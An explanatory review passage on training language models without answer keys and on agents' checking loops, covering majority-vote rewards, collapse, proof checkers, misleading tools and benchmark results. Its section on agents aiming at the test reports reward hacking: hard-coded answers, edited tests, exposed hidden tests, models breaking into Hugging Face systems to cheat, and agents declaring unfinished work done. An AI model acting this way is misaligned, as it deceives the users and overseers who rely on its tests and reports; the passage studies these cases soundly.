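The usual substitute for an answer key is a majority vote among the model's own answers. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong on a question. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question eleven times, and each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 75% of the time. If each answer has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

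In practice, the chance of a correct answer varies between questions. If it is 80% on half of them and 40% on the other half, a single answer is still right 60% of the time, but the majority vote of eleven is right only about 62% of the time. At the extreme, all eleven answers are right on the same 60% of questions and wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing.

Majority voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. A correct answer that appears 40% of the time easily wins the vote if no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote's reliability depends on the question, partly because each vote uses a limited number of samples.

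If we consider each problem separately, training on votes should make the model settle on the answer it already favours. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this sharpening and argues that every reward based on a model's own confidence or agreement leads to it. Sharpening raises accuracy on problems where the favoured answer is right and lowers it on the rest. On this account, a model should end up about as accurate as its initial majority vote.

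### Training on the majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without showing it the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models answered correctly before and after this training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

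| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of these gains probably came from changes in how the models write answers rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 26% before training, with answers averaging 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) under a limit of 3,072. After training it scored 71% with answers averaging 624 tokens, so it may have learned to finish within the limit. On the hardest problems it improved only from 22% to 39%. Qwen models can also improve when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness, although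 the Llama results show that the gains aren't limited to Qwen.

Still, better habits don't obviously explain how the models became more accurate than their original majority votes. Before training, the majority vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After training, a single answer was right more often than that, and the majority vote was right on 85.2%.

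Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority label was initially right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

This figure overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose that out of 16 answers, three give the same wrong number, one is right, and the other twelve are wrong in different ways. Twelve of the 16 rewards are correct, because those twelve wrong answers receive no reward. But the only answers rewarded are the three that share a mistake, so a model trained on this problem alone would learn that mistake.

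### Why wrong labels can cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of problems and applies the sum to weights that all the problems share. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from other problems in the batch.

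A single wrong label therefore does little damage. The damage from many wrong labels depends on error coherence, the degree to which errors on different problems push the model in the same direction. A hundred people pushing a car in random directions move it about as far as ten pushing together.

Errors without a common direction likewise grow only with the square root of the number of wrong labels. The useful changes do share a direction, because the same good habits help with many problems. Once the batch is large enough, they grow in proportion to its size. The misdirected part of the update then shrinks relative to the useful part as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, it shrinks only to a floor:

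*ε (sₑ/s_g) √(ρₑ/ρ_g)*

Here *ε* is the share of problems with a wrong label, and *sₑ* and *s_g* are the typical sizes of an error and of a correct change. *ρₑ* measures how well errors on different problems align with each other, and *ρ_g* measures the same for correct changes. Increasing the batch size does not remove this floor.

To measure the alignment, Wilson and colleagues computed the changes that votes and true labels would each make to Qwen3-4B-Base on the same answers. On problems with a correct majority, the average alignment between true-label changes was 0.022, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. For voting errors, it was 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. Even an alignment of 0.022 adds up over a batch, because 256 problems form more than 32,000 pairs. The shared direction started to dominate at about 50 problems.

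As a result, on all five models tested, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within measurement error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

They also deliberately corrupted true rewards, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained one. The table shows how well the resulting update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base agreed with the uncorrupted one. A value of 1 means both updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means the corrupted update points away from the uncorrupted one. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

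| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The algebra explains the random column. If the program flips a reward *r* with probability *ε*, its average value becomes:

*(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r*

The training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so the constant *ε* cancels. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average update is 40% of its normal size but has the same direction. The length rule, by contrast, trains the model to favor short answers on every problem.

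The shop agent's incomplete sales log works like the length rule. It pushes every demand forecast down, so training on more forecasts at once would not cancel the error.

Error coherence also helps explain how a model can outperform its own majority vote. Before Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its votes, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The training set contained almost none of these problems, so the model must have learned something from other problems that helped with them. This doesn't violate the closed-loop bound, because the model was applying what it already knew to more problems.

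### Why true labels still ended ahead

Training on votes improved accuracy less than training on true labels when Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways on the same problems. After 20 steps, votes had raised the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, and true labels by 26.2. The gap was wider for the majority of 64 answers, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. If every update from votes pointed the right way, the two methods should have ended in the same place. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably, whereas training on true labels changed the most common answer to more of the problems.

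In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch didn't close the gap, so errors that fail to cancel within a batch probably aren't the main cause. Errors may instead build up from one step to the next. The alignment between errors at different steps was 0.03, well below the 0.40 for the useful changes but clearly above the 0.001 for random rewards. Over the nine steps measured, the errors added up slightly faster than random ones would.

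Wilson and colleagues don't show that this accounts for the whole gap. They point out that two updates can agree at every step examined and still lead to different models. Their training runs were also short and used only one model. After step 15, the answers of the model trained on votes became sharply more random, and the paper doesn't analyse those later steps.

### How label-free training collapses

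Longer training runs often go wrong. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. The writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree, which is meant to keep the problems hard but solvable. The solver gets a reward for matching its own majority answer.

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of loop for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on separate mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. They introduce this run as R-Zero, but in their appendices they describe it as a simpler loop that compared answers with the true ones. In their comparison of methods, accuracy with R-Zero itself peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and ended at 44.3%. Accuracy also rose and then declined with the four other methods they tested.

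In the simpler loop, the model stopped finding some solutions it had found earlier. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. If this loop did use the true answers, checking answers isn't enough to prevent decline when a model keeps training on a narrowing range of its own work.

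Developers can at least stop training in time, even without an answer key. Wang and colleagues fitted a small language model to each round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data were to predict. They stopped when the new data added little for two rounds in a row. Across the six methods, accuracy averaged 46.3% with this rule, compared with 39.0% after round 15 and 47.2% at the best possible stopping points.

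Wrong labels seem to drive the collapse under majority-vote rewards. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models using these rewards, and accuracy rose and then collapsed. When they used an answer key to remove the problems with wrong labels, training stayed stable. Label-free training has no answer key, so they also developed a way to choose which problems are most worth labelling. With true labels for 20% of the problems, this method closed much of the gap to full supervision.

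This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong labels cancel out. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) suggests how errors that look harmless at first could lead to collapse. The paper starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In extreme cases, a collapsed model gives the same answer to every problem and earns full reward because all its answers agree.

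In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers, and the model's preference between them depends partly on weights specific to that problem and partly on weights shared by all problems. If the shared part drifts slightly towards one answer, that answer wins a few more votes, and the rewards strengthen the drift. The model's preference on each problem also strengthens separately, and once it is strong enough, the drift can no longer change the model's answer to that problem.

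The outcome depends on which process is faster. With more training problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and settles more slowly, while the drift collects rewards from all of them. Collapse occurs above a critical number of problems:

*N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)*

Here *δ* is the size of the initial drift, *λ* is the influence of the shared weights on each answer, and *G* is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling *λ* cuts the critical number to about a quarter. With three votes per problem, the drift grows as long as the model gives its favourite answer less than about 79% of the time.

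Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. The formula predicted individual runs less well, because the network's internal connections changed during training. It ranked runs by risk, but it was no better at predicting which ones would collapse than guessing that all of them would.

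In both accounts, the danger is shared errors. The shared part of the errors stayed small over the 20 steps that Wilson and colleagues studied. In Ding's model, a small shared part could grow over a longer run, and larger batches help very little. Because Ding's network is far simpler than a language model, this way of reconciling the results is plausible but not established.

### Adding a verifier or a proof checker

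As training on votes makes a model's answers more alike, lucky hits become rarer. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoVerRL* that the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during TTRL training because the model increasingly repeated the same mistakes. They call this the "consensus trap".

Their remedy, which adds no labels, also trains the model to judge solutions, by accepting its majority answer and rejecting its rarest one. The model then skips problems where it judges most of the majority's solutions to be wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy of these judgements on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. After training, the model got 76.8% of the problems right on its first attempt and 79.6% after checking and revising its answers. So a model can learn some self-correction without an answer key, at least in mathematics. But if the majority answer is wrong and convincing,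 the model learns to accept the mistake.

An independent check can break that circle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to correct the vote. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a problem eight times, and the most frequent answer becomes the candidate.
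2. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean's formal language and looks for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, the answers that match the candidate earn a reward.
4. If not, the candidate gets a small penalty, and the other answers gain or lose reward according to how popular they are among themselves.

Checking only one candidate per problem reduces the computation needed. The last step lets training continue when the proof search fails, without rewarding a favoured but unproven candidate. The table shows average scores over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general abilities.

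| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on true labels, but another of Chen and colleagues' experiments makes differences of a few points hard to trust. They tested a variant that rewarded the majority answer even when Lean found no proof. By their formula, this gives exactly the same rewards as plain majority voting, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 with the variant and 41.4 with plain voting. Either the two setups differed in some other way or results vary a lot from run to run, perhaps because some runs collapse earlier than others.

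The checker also makes mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues trace the errors to steps before Lean's proof checking, such as the translation, where the software can state a slightly different problem and then prove the wrong thing. The method also needs problems that a person or program can state formally, so the shop agent can't use it to work out how many short deliveries a restaurant will forgive.

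## Do quick checks stand in for real outcomes?

Most agents at work use checks they can run immediately, such as software tests, recalculated spreadsheets and web searches. Agents rarely rely on introspection alone or wait for final outcomes. The checks bring in information from outside the model, which satisfies the weak form of Sutton's demand. Whether they can replace real outcomes depends on how well agents use the results and how often work that passes a check turns out well.

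### One loop, step by step

Suppose the shop agent writes a small program that converts a restaurant's order into crates. Lettuces come in crates of 12, so an order for 25 needs three crates. The first version divides 25 by 12 and drops the remainder, which gives two. When the agent runs its tests, one fails with the message "expected 3, got 2". In response, the agent makes the program add one crate to every result. That test now passes, but a second one fails because an order for 24 gives three crates instead of two. On the third attempt, the agent makes the program round up, and both tests pass.

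The tests show which versions are wrong. The agent also uses them to decide when to stop, just as the early self-correction experiments used the answer key. But the tests don't check whether the supplier still packs 12 lettuces in a crate.

Loops like this go back to two methods. In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes a note about why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. In CRITIC (2024), a model checks its draft with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and then revises it.

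### How much a checking loop adds

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measures what such loops contribute to Leni, an AI business analyst in commercial use. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that makes Leni, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results. The table compares the full system with a single model, which is Claude Opus 4.6 in the first two rows.

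| Benchmark | Task | Model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 400 spreadsheet edits | 80.25% | 91.25% |
| BullshitBench v2 | 100 questions with invented premises | 87% | 97% |
| GAIA (validation set) | 165 questions that need several tools | about 60% | 75.2% |

Checking accounts for only a small part of the gains on the spreadsheets and GAIA. On the spreadsheets, better prompts and scaffolding (the software that organises the work and gives the model its tools) added 9.5 of the 11 points, and the checking loop added the other 1.5. On GAIA, Dastidar estimates that separating planning from execution added about 10 points, a small specialist model that assigns each step to a suitable larger model added about 4, and the loop added about 1. The BullshitBench gain doesn't divide up this way. On that benchmark, the system has no outside source to consult, so it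 re-examines each claim in the question before answering.

The contribution was small because the spreadsheet loop missed most of Opus's errors. After Opus edits a workbook, the office program LibreOffice recalculates every formula. A small specialist model then compares the new values with the task, and Opus repairs anything it flags. Opus initially got 40 of the 397 tasks wrong. The specialist flagged eight of those 40 and no correct workbooks, and Opus repaired six of the eight.

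In the formula for a second look, *c* is then 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 and *b* is zero, so the loop did no harm but fixed only 15% of the errors. Dastidar hasn't yet classified the 32 errors that the specialist missed. A plausible reason for the misses is that LibreOffice can compute a formula's result but can't determine what the user wanted, so a model still has to judge whether the result fits the task.

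A higher catch rate would matter a lot in longer jobs. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the job succeeds about 60% of the time. Checking every step at Leni's rates would raise the success rate to 65%. If the checker caught 80% of errors instead of 20%, the success rate would be 82%. Dastidar expected the data to show that loops help more on longer tasks, but the data no longer showed this after the company corrected an inflated GAIA score.

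Dastidar attaches most importance to the finding that the loop works better when a specialist model does the checking than when the general model does. When Opus compared its own spreadsheets with the task, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. On BullshitBench, replacing the specialist with the general model reduced correct rejections by 4–5 points. But each comparison comes from a single internal run, and differences of less than about 3 points should be disregarded, according to the paper. The spreadsheet difference is four tasks out of 400, or one point. The company also didn't test a large model from another developer as the checker, so the specialist's advantage may come from its training rather than its independence.

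*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. Models answered questions by combining facts from several passages, one step at a time. When the models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. A separate verifier that compared each step with the passages raised accuracy by 8.8 points over the strongest alternative. The verifier was a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 11,500 examples of sound and faulty reasoning. Ordinary Qwen3-8B was also one of the models it checked, so here too the training may matter as much as having a separate verifier.

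### Good feedback, badly used

Even an excellent check helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, a second model that could see the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model had up to ten rounds to get it right.

The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the AIME 2024 mathematics test, even the best models stayed 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback. The researchers also examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. They attributed 63–100% of these failures, depending on the task and version, to the model failing to apply clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures include AIME, where they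 cover only the unsolved problems from a 30-problem test.

Detailed feedback did help. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback included explanations, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, models could reach the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones, but they often kept returning to the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues found no link between this repetition and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Discarding answers the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the level the feedback allowed.

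These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may resist feedback less. When a program listed every broken rule in a text, the strongest models of 2026 fixed nearly all of them. But in that task, models apply rules they already understand. Jiang and colleagues also had models multiply numbers under unfamiliar rules that conflicted with ordinary arithmetic. No model scored above 20% after ten rounds, although the feedback on that task was also less reliable. An agent that has wrongly learned to treat complaints as harmless would likewise need feedback that contradicts a habit.

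### Misleading feedback can be worse than none

An agent that acts on its feedback can be misled by errors in it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with correct tool results, no results, and misleading results. To produce the misleading results, they replaced the text a search should have returned with text from other pages, or shifted a calculator's answers by about 10%. The first two rows of the table show how closely the agent's answer matched the correct wording, from 0 to 100, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

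| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions spanning several Wikipedia pages, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, an agent with a misleading tool would have done better with no results at all. Even text on a related topic could mislead. Qwen scored 9.5 on the Wikipedia questions when it received related passages that lacked the answer. It recovered to 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and the later ones were accurate. So a source that misleads the agent in every round, such as the shop's incomplete sales log, is more dangerous than one that misleads it only at first.

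Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies at corruption rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised scores by between 1.4 and 5.7 points. The other remedy ran each search twice and withheld the result unless both versions largely agreed. It raised Qwen's score by 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points respectively, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points.

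With Qwen, the double search accepted no corrupted results, so undetected corruption can't explain the small gains. It probably rejected many clean results too. At 30% corruption, two independent results are both clean only 49% of the time, and the double search accepted 51% of results. An agent that rejects a result also has to fall back on what it already knows. At 70% corruption, the double search raised Qwen's success rate by 50 points on the 60 questions it could answer without evidence, and lowered it by about 5 points on the other 240. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so it had almost nothing to fall back on.

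Qwen often expressed more doubt when the results were misleading, but it followed them anyway. All the models in these experiments are old, and current ones may be less likely to accept what their tools return. Even then, an agent that doubts a result needs another source of information to do better than guess.

### When tests pass but maintainers object

The researchers in those experiments made the checks wrong on purpose, but ordinary software tests can be accurate and still miss things that matter. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares test results with the opinions of the people who maintain the software. It uses the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which gives an agent a reported fault from an open-source project and runs tests on the agent's patch, meaning its proposed change to the code.

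Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. But maintainers are inconsistent judges, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already adopted. METR therefore expressed the agents' acceptance rates as a share of that 68%. The adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the test pass rates, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment.

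The maintainers objected to some patches only because of poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the reported fault. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer would, so a round of review might have made many of these patches acceptable. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

Maintainers, like tests, judge a patch before its real outcome is known. Nobody in METR's experiment deployed the patches to see whether they caused trouble, so the comparison shows that tests miss much of what experienced people care about, but it doesn't show how well either tests or maintainers predict the outcome.

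Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail. Others check too little and let incomplete solutions pass, which human reviewers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. An agent that trusts an overly strict test may revise correct code and make it worse.

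### When agents aim at the test

The link between passing a test and doing good work can weaken when an agent works towards the test itself. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, including a database and the core of an operating system. The agents could run a visible set of tests that covered each feature separately. A hidden set then combined the features, as the instructions had said real users would. For the database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The researchers measured:

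*gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate*

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43–48 points lower, depending on how it searched for solutions. The largest gap was 21 points on jobs of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on jobs of over 25,000 lines, though size alone explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents keep revising did not reliably close the gap, because they could add a fix for each visible test without making the parts work together. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead produced 2,900 lines that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers.

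Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. But as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove that an agent cheated. It may have tried honestly and failed at the hardest part. The program is broken either way for someone who relies on the visible tests, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Better tests will help an honest agent improve, but a cheating agent may look for a way around those too.

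Reading the code can help distinguish solutions that work from those that only pass the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems where agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Hidden tests also work only while they stay hidden. Rogero (2026) collected recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. An auditing model also judged that 63% of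 Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from finding a known fix.

Cursor, the coding-tool company that ran that audit, also reran benchmarks under stricter conditions, and in one comparison the pass rate of Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor found this kind of cheating to be far more common in newer models, apart from the GPT models, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models. Both findings could be true if stronger agents are better both at doing the work and at finding shortcuts, and if the benchmark determines which ability matters more.

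Serious cases seem rarer in everyday use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) found that agents severely oversold their results in 1.8% of the real coding sessions it examined, for example by declaring unfinished work done. That figure excludes milder cases, and users who look only at the tests can't easily notice an exaggerated report.

### Why an agent cannot tell which rewards to trust

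*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot learn from experience which checks are reliable. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

In their model, each state *s* of the world has a true reward *R(s)* between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward:

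*R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))*

Here *Cₛ* is a corruption function, which can distort the reward differently in each state. It returns the true reward where the sensor works, but always returns 1 in the shower.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1 − *R(s)* and the corruption differs so that the observations stay the same. In one world, for example, baking cakes might be useful and the shower reading false, while in its mirror, standing in the shower is useful and the cake reading is false. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, however much data it collects, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other.

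Everitt and colleagues state the result in terms of regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible policy would. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any agent:

*worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any agent*

The most careful agent can therefore do at most twice as well, by this measure, as the worst one.

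The theorem allows for every conceivable corruption, but Everitt and colleagues show that making corruption rare doesn't by itself solve the problem. Even if the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt and that good states are common, it can still end up with nearly the maximum regret. An agent that allows for corruption can do as badly as one that takes every reward at face value. This is because the agent learns about each state's reward only when it is in that state, so the robot can find out what the shower is worth only by standing in it with a broken sensor.

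The agent can succeed if it can also learn about a state from elsewhere. Suppose that corruption depends on where the agent is when it makes an observation, and that at most *q* states corrupt what it sees. The agent can then work out all the true rewards if, for every state, it can observe the reward from one of these:

- a state that the designers have made safe, and that the agent knows to be safe
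- more than 2*q* different states

In the second case, at most *q* observations are wrong, so the majority must be right. If one state is corrupt, three viewpoints are enough. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower does any good. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover mistakes that trap the agent or cause permanent damage.

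The majority rule works here because the assumptions limit how many viewpoints can be wrong, whereas any number of one model's repeated answers can be wrong.

If no second viewpoint is available, designers can make the agent pursue its reward less hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among all states with a high observed reward instead of going to the very highest. If good states are plentiful and the agent can stay where it chooses, its average regret per step is at most:

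*1 − (1 − √(q/N))²*

Here *N* is the total number of states. If 0.1% of them are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. Similarly, a developer could choose at random among many programs that pass the tests. But this helps only if few of those programs cheat, and training that rewards cheating makes such programs more common.

### When a quick check is a fair substitute

A check has to be independent of the agent, and handing the work to a second model isn't enough to ensure that. The agent must not be able to edit the tests, look up the answers or choose what gets measured. The checker should also use evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as a recalculated spreadsheet cell or the supplier's own price list. The US standards agency NIST similarly asks that automatic graders capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the models they grade. Several checks are better than one only if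 a single fault can't make most of them wrong.

An independent check doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. LibreOffice was independent of Leni, but the loop still missed most of the errors in Leni's spreadsheets. A proof checker covers everything that matters once someone has stated the problem correctly, which is why it can replace an answer key in training. Tests of single features don't cover how the features interact, and a shop's budget check doesn't cover whether the restaurant will be satisfied. Passing such a check is good evidence for the part of the job it covers, but weak evidence for the rest.

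A check's verdicts don't show how much it misses, so someone has to compare a random sample of them with later outcomes. In a sample of only 100 approved orders, all could turn out well even if the true failure rate were about 3%. Rejected work needs review too, because an overly strict check's mistakes appear only there. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 reported faults, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the faults.

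Developers also need to repeat the comparison between the check and real outcomes whenever they change the agent, because a more capable agent may pass the same check in a way that earlier versions never found. A developer can make the comparison within days if a program crashes as soon as customers use it, but a shop has to wait weeks to learn whether approved orders kept a restaurant as a customer.

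## Do agents learn from consequences that arrive late?

An agent learns from an outcome only if it notices the outcome, works out which of its decisions caused it, and then acts differently. The long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton propose would at least put the restaurant's reaction in the shop agent's record. The agent could still overlook the reaction, blame the wrong cause, or write down the right lesson without changing its behavior, and leading models did all three in a large experiment from November 2026.

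### Tracing an outcome to a decision

AI researchers have studied credit assignment, the problem of tracing an outcome to the decisions behind it, since Marvin Minsky wrote about it in 1961. Reinforcement learning measures an action's contribution by its advantage:

*A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*

*Q(s, a)* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then returns to its usual policy. *V(s)* is what it can expect if it follows its usual policy throughout. Suppose a shop makes $6,500 a quarter on average under its usual policy, and $6,600 if it also delivers today's restaurant order in full. Delivering in full then has an advantage of $100.

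Measuring an advantage by trying both courses many times and comparing the averages takes far too long when outcomes are slow. If quarterly profit varies by about $2,000 for unrelated reasons, the shop would need about 3,200 quarters (800 years) of each course before a $100 difference was twice its standard error.

People who run shops manage with far less data because they can often guess what caused what. Language models can do some of this too. In the method that *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* presents, a model reads everything that followed an action and writes advice about it. The agent then faces the same decision again with the advice in its prompt. If the advice makes an action more likely, the method gives that action a higher advantage:

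*A(s, a) ≈ β ln [π′(a|s) / π(a|s)]*

Here *π* is the action's probability without the advice, *π′* is its probability with it, and *β* sets the scale. The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every action in that state. The researchers tested the method in a small game where the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It needed about a hundredth of the data that averaging did. But a language model's training already covers the fact that keys open doors. It may not cover how many short deliveries a restaurant will tolerate, and in that case the advice is a guess.

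### A simulated quarter at a wholesaler

SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler, tests whether agents act on delayed consequences. Bansal and the two colleagues who built it work at Oro AI, which publishes the benchmark.

Over 90 days, the agent buys 18 to 20 perishable items and sells them to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Every morning it can search the business records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and edit its notes. It can also switch on "cover" for a customer, which keeps that customer happy but uses up cash. If the customer's order is short, the simulator buys the missing goods locally at 6 a.m., at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

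Each of six businesses comes in three versions. A short delivery reduces a customer's later orders in the customer-loss version but not in the normal version. The supplier-shock version adds a second problem, because the cheapest supplier starts to deliver late and cancel more often on orders placed from Day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first morning in all three versions, so it can only learn which one it is in from later events. If an agent protects its customers just as much in the normal version as in the others, the customers' reactions probably didn't change its behaviour.

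Sixteen models played every version of every business three times, which produced 859 valid quarters. The table shows average profit per quarter for some of the models and for three programs that don't use a language model.

| Buyer | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
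| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16) | −$8,667 |

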